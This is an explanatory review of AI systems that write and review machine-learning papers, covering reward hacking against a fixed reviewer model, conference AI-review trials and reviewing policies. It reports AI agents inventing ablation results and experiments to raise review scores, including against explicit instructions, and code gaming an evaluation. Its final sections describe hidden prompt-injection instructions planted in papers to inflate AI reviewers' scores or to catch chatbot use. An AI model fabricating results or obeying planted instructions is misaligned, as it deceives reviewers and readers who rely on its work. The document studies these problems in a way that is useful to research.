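For the next stage, Weng and colleagues took 4,152 recent machine learning papers and kept only their reference lists. Each round uses a third of the lists. CycleResearcher writes three drafts from each list, and CycleReviewer scores them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring drafts become a preference pair, and the middle draft goes unused. CycleResearcher trains on the pairs once, and the updated model writes the drafts for the next round.

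The training method is Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024. For a reference list *x*, a better draft *y*<sub>w</sub> and a worse draft *y*<sub>l</sub>, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right) - \lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

Here π is the probability that CycleResearcher gives to a draft, and |*y*| is the draft's length in tokens. Dividing by the length gives an average per token, so that a long draft does not look less probable than a short one simply because it has more tokens. The constant β sets how strongly the difference between the two drafts' averages affects the loss, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin γ keeps the loss sizable unless the model favors the better draft by a clear amount.

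Suppose β is 2, γ is 0.5, and the average log probability per token is −1.0 for the better draft and −1.1 for the worse one. The number inside the brackets is 2 × 0.1 − 0.5, or −0.3, and the first part of the loss is 0.85. If training widens the gap between the averages from 0.1 to 0.4, the number becomes 0.3 and that part of the loss falls to 0.55.

The last term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the better draft. The first part depends only on the difference between the drafts, so without this term the model could reduce the loss by making both drafts less probable, as long as the worse one's probability fell faster. Its writing could then deteriorate. When Weng and colleagues removed the term, CycleResearcher began to repeat itself and make serious errors, and its average score from CycleReviewer dropped from 5.36 to 4.91.

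SimPO needs less memory than Direct Preference Optimization, the better-known method it builds on, because it doesn't keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. It uses only which of the two drafts scored higher, so a lead of a quarter of a point, which could easily be an error by CycleReviewer, counts as much as a lead of three points.

Papers in Research-14k average 28,000 tokens, but because of memory limits, this stage of training used only the first 18,000 tokens of each text for the smallest model and the first 10,000 for the two larger ones. CycleReviewer scored the whole paper, so if a draft lost because of a weak experiment near the end, the training could penalize its introduction and method instead.

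### 7.02 from the reviewer, 4.8 from the experts

Preference training raised the scores modestly. The 12-billion-parameter CycleResearcher averaged 5.12 with supervised fine-tuning alone and 5.36 with the full procedure. On the same scale, CycleReviewer gave 955 preprints by human authors an average of 5.24 and accepted conference papers an average of 5.69. The largest CycleResearcher averaged 5.15, lower than the smallest.

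Selection raised the scores much more. When Weng and colleagues had the smallest model write 100 papers and kept the one that CycleReviewer scored highest, the average score rose to 7.02. The lowest score on each simulated panel averaged 6.01 for papers selected this way, compared with 3.91 for accepted papers written by humans.

Weng and colleagues then asked three experienced researchers in natural language processing to review papers under ICLR's 2024 guidelines. Each read ten best-of-100 papers by CycleResearcher and ten by the AI Scientist, without knowing who or what had written them.

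| | CycleReviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers by humans | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, one draft | 5.36 | not reported |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted human-written papers, while human experts scored them 1.6 points below. CycleReviewer and the experts did agree that CycleResearcher's papers were better than the AI Scientist's.

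A reviewer model's scores can be accurate in general but misleading when used to select papers. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 drafts favors good drafts, but also drafts that the reviewer happens to overrate. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the rise from 5.36 to 7.02 implies a standard deviation of about 0.66 between drafts. If half of that variance were real quality and half were CycleReviewer's error, only half of the rise would be real, and an independent judge with the same standards would give the selected papers about 6.2. If all of the variance were error, that judge would give them 5.36, the same as a draft picked at random.

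The experts scored the selected CycleResearcher papers below 5.36, CycleReviewer's score for ordinary CycleResearcher papers, so selection can't fully explain why CycleReviewer scored the selected papers higher than the experts did. CycleReviewer may overrate AI-written papers in general, or these three experts may be stricter than ICLR's reviewers. The AI Scientist papers offer a rough check, because the experts also scored those lower than CycleReviewer did, by 0.7 points. Subtracting 0.7 from 5.36 gives about 4.65 as an estimate of the experts' score for ordinary CycleResearcher papers. By this estimate, picking the best of 100 drafts raised the experts' score by only about 0.15 points, while raising CycleReviewer's by 1.66.

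These are very small samples, and Weng and colleagues don't report how much the expert ratings varied. If they varied as much as ratings at ICLR, an average like 4.8 has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 points. The estimated gain of 0.15 could therefore be wrong by more than half a point. The shortfall of 1.6 points against accepted papers is too large to be due to chance in which papers the experts read, but part of it may be because the three experts were unusually strict. Expert ratings of some unselected drafts would have shown more directly what the selection achieved.

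Weng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. CycleReviewer stayed fixed while CycleResearcher trained against it, so CycleResearcher could exploit any weakness in the reviewer in every round. As a check, they trained a second reviewer on the test portion of Review-5k. It gave CycleResearcher's ordinary drafts 5.29, close to the original score of 5.36, which they took as a sign of genuine research ability.

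The check makes it unlikely that CycleResearcher had only learned the quirks of one reviewer. But both reviewers started from Mistral-Large-2 and were trained on reviews from the same conference and year, so they probably share many weaknesses. In particular, both would score a plausible invented result as if it were real. The check also covered ordinary drafts rather than the best-of-100 papers, where the disagreement with human experts appeared.

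### DeepReviewer becomes a yardstick

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used DeepReviewer to judge papers by DeepScientist, a later system from the same research group. DeepScientist starts from a published method and tries to beat its results. Unlike CycleResearcher, it runs real experiments. It generated about 5,000 ideas for three tasks, tested about 1,100 of them and found 21 improvements. Three human experts supervised the process and filtered out invented content.

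DeepReviewer gave the five resulting papers an average of 5.90 and accepted 60% of them. It accepted none of 28 public papers by other AI systems. A panel of two ICLR reviewers and one person ICLR had invited to be an area chair gave the same five papers an average of 5.00, close to the average for ICLR 2025 submissions. DeepReviewer and the panel differed most on soundness, which DeepReviewer rated 2.90 out of 4 and the panel 2.27. The *DeepScientist* paper itself appeared at ICLR 2026.

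DeepReviewer also rated six public CycleResearcher papers, giving them an average of 3.75 and accepting none, although CycleReviewer had accepted about a third of CycleResearcher's drafts. DeepReviewer is stricter in general, since it also rated the AI Scientist's papers about a point lower than CycleReviewer had, but for CycleResearcher the difference was 1.6 points. The extra 0.6 is consistent with CycleResearcher having learned to write papers that CycleReviewer in particular rates highly, though the two reviewers may not have rated the same papers.

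### Jr. AI Scientist and its authors' own checks

The most informative comparison comes from a University of Tokyo group that did not help build DeepReviewer. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that imitates a new student in a research lab. It receives one published paper and its code, looks for limitations, and tries improvements until one beats the original. It then tests variations of the new method and writes a paper. A commercial coding agent, Claude Code, does most of the programming and writing.

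Miyai and colleagues generated six new papers from each of three published papers. One of the team, who knew the original paper well, picked the best of each set of six after reading the text, results and code. DeepReviewer rated the three chosen papers 5, 6 and 6.25, an average of 5.75, while all 18 papers averaged 5.30. The table compares DeepReviewer's average ratings in the two projects.

| System and number of papers | In *DeepScientist* | In *Jr. AI Scientist* |
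|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 (3) | 2.33 | 2.75 |
| AI-Researcher (7) | 2.57 | 3.25 |
| AI Scientist (10) | 3.35 | 3.30 |
| CycleResearcher-12B (6) | 3.75 | 3.92 |
| Zochi (2) | 4.63 | 4.50 |
| The team's own system | 5.90 (5 papers) | 5.75 (3 papers) |

DeepReviewer gave a 6 to the draft that Miyai and colleagues chose for the starting paper LoCoOp, and gave 6.25 and 6.50 to two others. They read those two and found more invented numbers and claims than in their chosen draft. A program that kept the highest-scoring draft, as in the best-of-100 procedure, would have kept a worse paper.

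The chosen papers had serious faults too. Miyai and colleagues compared them line by line with the code and the results. They found irrelevant citations, unclear descriptions of the method, and claims about figures that the figures didn't support, but no invented citations or main results. In one paper, the method section describes a step that exists in the code but was never used. Two of the three papers report additional experiments that never took place, though the instructions explicitly forbade this. Such inventions tend to appear in secondary analyses, which readers are less likely to check closely.

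The team also sent papers from an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems are both authors and reviewers. The reviewers were general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, prompted with sample ICLR reviews. They called the work technically sound and praised its thorough ablation studies (tests that remove or change one part of a method at a time). But they also found the gains small, the ideas incremental, the comparisons too few and the theory thin. The conference rejected the papers, and Miyai and colleagues accept the reviewers' criticisms.

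During the development of Jr. AI Scientist, feedback from AI reviewers led to invented results. The system revises its drafts using comments from prompted reviewers based on GPT-4o. When a reviewer criticized a draft for insufficient ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. Telling the agent not to invent data wasn't enough. Giving it a clear, detailed summary of the real results helped more but didn't stop the problem completely.

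No model's parameters changed in that process. The pressure came only from asking for a revision that would satisfy the reviewer. CycleResearcher's training created a similar pressure with even fewer constraints, because all of its results were made up. Of two drafts on the same topic, the one with more impressive made-up numbers had a good chance of becoming the preferred example.

### Other judges and other verdicts

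By 2026, several teams were judging AI-written papers with newer general-purpose models. *ScientistOne* (2026) used ScholarPeer, a tool-using reviewer built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate 15 papers by DeepScientist on a new set of tasks. The papers averaged 2.5 out of 10, and ScholarPeer accepted one. They averaged 3.1 out of 4 for clarity but only 1.7 for soundness. DeepReviewer had given other DeepScientist papers an average of 5.90 and accepted 60% of them, but the two sets of papers had not gone through the same human checks.

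In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) ran CycleResearcher and three other systems on 15 research proposals from FARS, a commercial system that had also written a paper on each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the CycleResearcher papers the lowest possible overall score, 1 out of 5, and GPT-5.4 gave them a 2. The FARS papers averaged between 2.1 and 2.5. The judges said that one CycleResearcher paper identified the problem correctly but never explained how its method would work.

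That result may be weak evidence about the original CycleResearcher, because Ravideshik and Kejriwal list GPT-4o as the language model behind all four systems. They also describe CycleResearcher's earlier score of 5.36 as out of 5, but the scale went up to 10. Gemini's and Claude's rankings of the papers had a correlation of 0.907, mostly because both models separated FARS's papers from the rest, almost all of which they gave a 1.

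The AI Scientist's developers kept using a prompted reviewer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that a reviewer based on OpenAI's o4-mini reached 69% balanced accuracy on ICLR decisions, compared with 66% for humans. *AppliedScientist* (2026) also tested its reviewer against ICLR's human scores before using it to guide revisions of a paper and score each version. Such tests are a sensible first step, but CycleReviewer had done well on a similar one, scoring ordinary ICLR papers close to the human average, and it still rated the best-of-100 papers above accepted ones.

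### What the text of a paper can't show

Trained reviewers have practical advantages as judges. Miyai and colleagues ran DeepReviewer on a single graphics processor, whereas the three experts who read CycleResearcher's papers each needed a week for 20 papers. Because the weights are public, other researchers can use the same judge years later, while a company can change or withdraw a commercial model. The scores can also be repeatable. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) had a compressed copy of DeepReviewer score 200 papers twice without writing out reviews, and each paper got the same score both times, even though the second run was in reverse order.

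That repeatability depends on using the same setup. *DeepScientist* and *Jr. AI Scientist* probably scored the same public papers, since their paper counts match, but their average scores for AI-Researcher differ by almost 0.7 points. Both ranked the systems in the same order, so DeepReviewer seems more reliable for detecting large differences between systems than for giving exact scores.

An AI reviewer can give perfectly repeatable judgments and still make the same mistake every time. DeepReviewer can search the literature, but neither it nor CycleReviewer examines the code or result files behind a paper, so they can't tell from a well-written table whether anyone ran the experiment. A careful reader can catch some false claims from the text alone. *ScientistOne* describes a paper that claimed a delay of under a millisecond while its own table showed 7.9 milliseconds. An invented ablation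 study with consistent numbers would contain no such contradiction. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that prompted reviewers often accepted fabricated papers.

Human reviewers usually rely on the text too, but fabrication is much more common in some AI-written work than a reviewer would expect from human authors. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from tests that checked more than the text. In AstaBench, a set of tests for research agents, the paper indicated success but the code or other files contradicted it for 16% of the checks on required research steps. In MLR-Bench, another test, Claude Code produced unverified results from synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks.

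Miyai and colleagues therefore want AI reviewers to examine the code and result files along with the paper. That would expose experiments that never took place, but it could miss real experiments that are invalid. For example, one of their starting papers, GL-MCM, is about telling images of known categories from images of unknown ones. The usual test program processes the images in batches that contain only one of the two kinds. Jr. AI Scientist often wrote code that adjusted the scores using statistics from each batch. Those statistics differ depending on the kind of image in the batch, so the adjustment improved the results for an invalid reason. A reviewer with access to the code would still have needed to know how researchers in that field run their tests to recognize the mistake.

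## Conference trials and the effect of AI feedback on authors and reviewers, 2025–2026

Several conferences have tested AI feedback on their authors and reviewers, and one research team has tested it on people who posted preprints to arXiv. All these trials used prompted general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-5, so they are only indirect evidence about fine-tuned reviewers. No study appears to have examined authors who revised their papers with CycleReviewer, DeepReviewer or OpenReviewer. The closest case is the ICLR 2025 workshop whose reviewers could consult DeepReviewer, but Zhu and colleagues reported no measurements from it.

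The trials also measured different outcomes. An author may like a review but ignore it, or follow its advice without improving the paper.

### AI comments on reviews at ICLR 2025

At ICLR 2025, the AI system commented on reviews rather than papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check each new review for three problems: vague or unsupported criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model wrote comments independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicking, and a fifth formatted the result. The comments appeared on OpenReview about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review. Only that reviewer and the program chairs could see them, and the reviewer could ignore them.

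Before reviewing began, Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned each paper to one of three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive comments. This selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as a control group. Only 18,946 of the selected reviews received comments, because the system found nothing to improve in 2,692 and its comments on the other 829 failed automated checks.

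Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% figure leaves out the selected reviews that got no comments, most of which were already good. Even if none of those were updated, the rate across all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback raised the update rate by at least 13 percentage points.

| | Control group | Selected for feedback |
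|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review before authors saw it | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's answer to that reply | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Reviews that changed after feedback grew by 80 words on average. But reviewers chose whether to revise, and those who submitted early revised more often, so those who revised may have been more conscientious to begin with. The random assignment gives a fairer estimate of the effect, 14 extra words per review selected for feedback.

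Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues took these examples from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the comments they received. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted only 12,222 of 69,836 comments, according to a count by Claude itself. The revised reviews were also usually longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research showing that length biases people who evaluate reviews. The test suggests that reviews improve when reviewers follow most of the advice, which few of them did.

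Some of the published examples show why a more specific review isn't always better. One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The AI pointed out that the paper had a table of results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked for results on Llama 3 with a particular dataset, which replaced a question the paper had already answered with a new request. Another reviewer added two questions that exactly match the AI's suggested wording, although Thakkar and colleagues had designed the system to help reviewers express their own points, not to supply new ones.

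The feedback had no significant effect on average scores or acceptance. The table's acceptance rates compare papers that had at least one selected review with papers that had none. With roughly 7,700 and 3,850 papers in the two groups, the difference of 1.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the feedback could have raised acceptance by as much as 3 points or had no effect. The trial also can't show whether the decisions became more accurate.

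### AI reviews beside human ones at AAAI-26

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence went further. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that all 22,977 papers in full review for the main track received a clearly labeled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and they didn't replace any human reviewer. Generating them all took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, covered by credits OpenAI donated.

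Biswas and colleagues then asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews. They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents marked their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria that applied to both kinds. The table shows the five largest leads and the three criteria on which human reviews did better.

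| Criterion | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
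| Not overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

The people who chose to answer may not be typical. The overall averages also mix groups in different proportions, since authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors have more reason to resent human reviews, which came with scores that could get their papers rejected. This could make human reviews look worse in the combined figures, and the AI reviews' advantage was larger among authors than among committee members.

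Of the respondents, 53.9% judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% disagreed. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that the AI review raised important points the human reviewers had left out, and 37.6% disagreed.

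The most common complaint in the 320 usable written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Commenters also complained that it dwelt on minor issues, wrote too much, misread parts of papers and had a shallow grasp of the research area. The complaint about novelty may be partly due to the instructions, which told GPT-5 to disregard preprints when looking for related work, even though much machine learning research first appears as preprints. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found no invented references, a common fault of language models. The only error was a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

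They also tested the system on 783 versions of published papers with errors planted in them. According to an LLM judge, the full system reported 64% of the planted errors, while a single prompt with no separate stages reported 43%. The full system did worst on errors concerning a paper's significance, reporting 45% of them, which fits the respondents' main complaint.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* offers some support for the complaint about length. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 review 50 ICLR 2026 submissions using instructions they wrote themselves. Its reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human ones. GPT-5 proposed an action for every weakness it raised, while human reviewers did so for 69% of theirs. The AI models in the study also asked for extra experiments or analyses more often than human reviewers did.

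Every paper at AAAI-26 got an AI review, so there was no control group. The pilot shows that many people liked the reviews, but it can't show whether the reviews changed the conference's decisions or led to better papers.

### Whether authors act on feedback and improve their papers

Before the ICML 2026 submission deadline, authors could get private AI feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which is built on Gemini models. The tool commented on about 4,500 papers. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 73.3% of the 869 authors who answered a survey found the feedback very or mostly helpful. Among respondents whose papers included experiments, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new ones. Among those with theoretical results, 35.4% said it had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix.

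These answers come from a minority of users, and the Google researchers and conference organizers who ran the program reported them. The survey had no comparison group of authors who received no feedback, some of whom would also have run late experiments or repaired proofs. Fixing a real gap in a proof clearly improves a paper, but an extra experiment may take work and add little.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that did have a control group. The researchers randomly divided 31,020 arXiv preprints from the first half of 2024 into two groups. They emailed authors in one group (15,542 papers) a link to AI feedback on their work and sent nothing to authors in the other. Over the next month, papers in the feedback group had 12.55% more revisions than those in the control group, or one extra revision for every 200 papers.

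The effect on authors who read the feedback must have been larger, since the average includes those who never opened the email. But any email about a preprint might prompt some authors to update it, and the control group got no email. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feedback itself mattered, because in what they call an exploratory analysis, changes to the content were somewhat more common among revisions by authors who had received it.

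The increase was 19.9% for papers whose contacted authors all worked outside English-speaking countries. It was also larger for authors with shorter careers and fewer influential papers. Wang and colleagues conclude that AI feedback may most help people who have few colleagues to ask. The pattern is plausible, but they found a significant effect in one group and no significant effect in the other, which doesn't establish that the groups differ. They also didn't assess whether the revised papers were better than the originals.

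The nearest evidence of actual improvement comes from a narrower task than reviewing. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how an AI agent checked the code behind 36 accepted papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Authors first stated which tables and figures their code should reproduce and what might prevent it. The agent then tried to reproduce 133 results. It failed on 85, but in 68 of those cases it judged that it did not need to ask the authors for anything, since a dataset may be private, for example, or an experiment too long to repeat.

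The conference raised 20 human-approved issues in ten papers, including missing code and disagreements between the code and the paper. The authors repaired or explained them, and human reviewers closed all 20, although they could not confirm full reproduction in every case. The conference would not publish a paper with an unresolved issue, so authors had a strong reason to respond. There was no control group here either, but someone could check whether each fault remained after the repair, which is seldom possible with the general advice in a review.

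NeurIPS designed a trial for 2026 that could give clearer evidence of how AI affects reviewers. For each paper, the trial randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without AI, to chat freely with a language model, or to use the model with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition each reviewer was in. The trial measures the quality of the reviews, not of the papers that authors go on to write. No results seem to be out yet.

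### Reviewers' unofficial use of AI

Many reviewers already use chatbots outside conference trials. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran a detector from Pangram, a company that sells such tools, on the reviews for ICLR 2026. The detector labeled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. It detected some AI involvement, including light editing, in more than half.

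As a control, Emi ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It labeled none of them as fully AI-generated, about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that this control set contained more than 10,000 reviews. If none of 10,000 human reviews were wrongly labeled fully AI-generated, the true rate of that error is unlikely to exceed 3 in 10,000, or about 23 of the roughly 76,000 reviews in 2026. Mislabeled human reviews therefore can't explain much of the 21%.

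A reviewer might work out all the criticisms alone and then have a chatbot rewrite the notes. The 2022 control reviews contain no such cases, so they don't show how often the detector would label one "fully AI-generated". Some of the 15,899 reviews may therefore contain a human's judgment in a chatbot's words. The detector may also have missed other AI-written reviews, especially if reviewers had edited them.

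Emi found that ratings rose with the amount of AI involvement in a review, and inferred that reviewers were letting the chatbot judge the paper. This is probably true in many cases, because chatbots prompted to review papers tend to be generous, but people who use chatbots may also be more lenient themselves. Anyone training a fine-tuned reviewer on the ICLR 2026 reviews therefore has a reason to filter them for AI involvement first.

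ICLR responded to complaints about such reviews by reminding reviewers that they must disclose their use of language models and take responsibility for the output. According to Plagiarism Today, the conference also said it would not base decisions on detection tools alone, because of the risk of false accusations.

### The rules and their enforcement

ICML had two sets of rules for its 2026 reviewers. Policy A banned language models in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own writing, but not to summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or write the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own paper, but any who were also reviewers then had to be willing to follow it themselves.

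Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that they chose this arrangement because the community was divided. Of the 74 past reviewers who answered a survey, about 40% strongly preferred a ban when reviewing and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rules. As authors, about half would have required a ban. The organizers also admit that they can't enforce parts of Policy B, such as the requirement to use only models that protect the paper's privacy.

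The organizers found a way to catch some violations of Policy A. They hid instructions in each PDF telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person checked every review that the method flagged.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, broke the rule. They came from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Each ICML submission must have one of its authors nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were such nominees. The conference rejected all 497 papers for which they were responsible, about 2% of submissions. The organizers estimated a 0.0001 probability that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

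The 1% at ICML is compatible with the 21% at ICLR because ICML looked only at reviewers who had promised not to use AI, and its method catches mainly those who upload the PDF and paste the model's answer into the form. A reviewer who learned of the hidden instructions could easily avoid detection, and the models didn't always follow them. A flagged review isn't necessarily bad, and Agarwal and colleagues say explicitly that they made no judgment about quality or intentions.

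Other venues have chosen different rules. In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the policies of 48 high-impact medical journals and 63 leading conferences in AI and related fields.

| Policy on AI use by reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Partly allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

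The conferences that partly allow AI mostly permit help with language. The medical journals are more concerned with confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 that partly allow AI forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. AAAI was the only conference in the survey that ran its own AI reviewing program. Reviewers may not welcome such programs. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

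### Confidentiality, accountability and reviewing skill

A submitted paper is usually confidential, and a reviewer who pastes it into a commercial chatbot may be giving the company a copy. Conferences can negotiate better terms than most individual reviewers. For AAAI-26, OpenAI agreed not to log the papers or the reviews. NeurIPS promised authors who tried Google's feedback tool that their submissions would not be used for training.

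Open-weight models such as DeepReviewer avoid the problem more directly, because a reviewer can run them without sending the paper to any company. ICML counts models that reviewers host themselves as compliant with its privacy rule. DeepReviewer-14B runs on a single graphics processor, but the 123-billion-parameter CycleReviewer needs much more computing power. In Best mode, even a local copy of DeepReviewer sends search terms based on the paper to an outside search engine, and those terms could reveal an unpublished idea.

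The rules also exist for reasons other than privacy. Policy B would still forbid a reviewer from asking a local copy of DeepReviewer for a paper's weaknesses, which is the model's main purpose. Some authors don't want any language model to read their submission, even one that runs locally.

ICML and ICLR both hold reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they used. But a reviewer can only take real responsibility for an AI's criticism after checking it. Emi relates an argument by the economist Alex Imas that finding out whether an AI review is any good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. This is too pessimistic for some criticisms, because confirming that an equation has a wrong sign can be much quicker than finding the mistake. Imas's argument is more convincing when the AI says that an idea isn't new or that the paper overlooks an important objection,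 because checking such claims takes knowledge of the field.

In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues argue, in reply to critics, that AI should be compared with human reviewing as it really is. They cite a 1998 experiment in which medical reviewers found, on average, only two of the eight weaknesses that researchers had planted in a paper. This is a good argument for using AI as an additional check, which may catch what people miss, but a weaker one for letting it replace a reviewer, since authors would still need someone to answer for a mistaken rejection. Porsdam Mann and colleagues favor supervised trials with clear measures of success.

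AAAI kept responsibility with people by labeling the AI reviews and leaving out scores. Some respondents to its survey still feared that AI reviews could mislead decision-makers and that relying on them would erode reviewing skill. People learn to review partly by working out what is wrong with a paper. A reviewer who starts from an AI's list of faults gets less of that practice and may be less able to tell when the list is wrong.

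The ICLR system is less open to this objection, because reviewers had to write a complete review before they saw any AI comments. It might teach them to be more specific. None of these trials tested whether AI help improves or weakens the reviews that people later write alone. There is some evidence, from authors rather than reviewers, that a single exposure can change habits. Among people in the arXiv trial who had used little AI in their writing, those who received the feedback used AI slightly more over the next year. A detector attributed 15.0% of the text in their later abstracts to AI, compared with 14.2% in the control group. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the ICLR trial for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, and recommend designing such tools to protect human expertise and responsibility.

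### What the developers allow

CycleReviewer's license prohibits using it for official reviewing, and DeepReviewer's license allows this only with written consent. Idahl and Ahmadi offer OpenReviewer as a tool for authors, not as a replacement for human reviewers.

Most of the objections carry less weight when authors use a model on their own drafts. They can share the paper with anyone they like, nobody else has to rely on the verdict, and they know the work well enough to reject many of the mistaken criticisms. They may still waste time on unnecessary experiments, or become overconfident if the model misses a serious error.

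The licenses are hard to enforce because anyone can download the weights, and the developers can't see what a reviewer does with a private copy. ICML's hidden phrases might not reveal its use either. The organizers tested them on leading general-purpose models, which generally follow instructions they find in a document, but a model trained only to write reviews might ignore such instructions.

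## Uniform reviews and scores that rise without better science, 2025–2026

ICML hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used chatbots. Authors can also hide instructions to try to get a better rating from an AI reviewer. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues planted such instructions in papers to test DeepReviewer and general-purpose models that used the AI Scientist's review procedure.

| | Normal rating | Rating with planted instructions | Increase |
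|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | 5.38 | 5.69 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.76 | 8.17 | 1.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 4.23 | 8.49 | 4.26 |

When papers contained concealed instructions for AI reviewers, DeepReviewer's soundness score, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by 0.12, compared with 1.10 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.38 for Gemini. Researchers have also hidden such instructions in their own papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 audit that found them in 18 arXiv preprints.

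### Why DeepReviewer's rating moved so little

Zhu and colleagues attribute DeepReviewer's resistance to planted instructions to its reasoning in stages before it gives a score, which they think keeps it focused on the quality of the work. They could have tested this easily, because Fast mode skips those stages. If the reasoning protects the model, planted instructions should raise ratings more in Fast mode than in Best mode, but they don't report this comparison. They give no results either for CycleReviewer, which was also trained on ICLR reviews but has no verification stage.

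The fine-tuning may explain the result. Every one of DeepReviewer's training examples taught it to respond to a paper with a review. Developers train general-purpose models to follow all kinds of instructions, so those models are more likely to follow one they find in a document. DeepReviewer had also learned that ICLR papers rarely average above 7, so a jump to 8.5 is unlikely whatever the paper contains.

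*Beyond Imitation* (2026) suggests another way stages can help. It tested several systems on 50 rejected papers with planted instructions. AI Reviewer's score changed only slightly, possibly because its final stage never received the planted text. DeepReviewer wouldn't have this protection, since the whole paper stays in its input while it writes the scores. MLR, which received each PDF as both text and images, detected the manipulation in 8 of the 50 papers. The planted words didn't show in the images. DeepReviewer reads only text, so it can't compare the two.

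The 2025 test also didn't include attackers who adapt to the model. *SafeReview* (2026) found that DeepReviewer was the most robust of the systems it compared, but became vulnerable to attacks optimized by reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that DeepReviewer isn't fully immune, and suggest adding manipulated papers to its training data.

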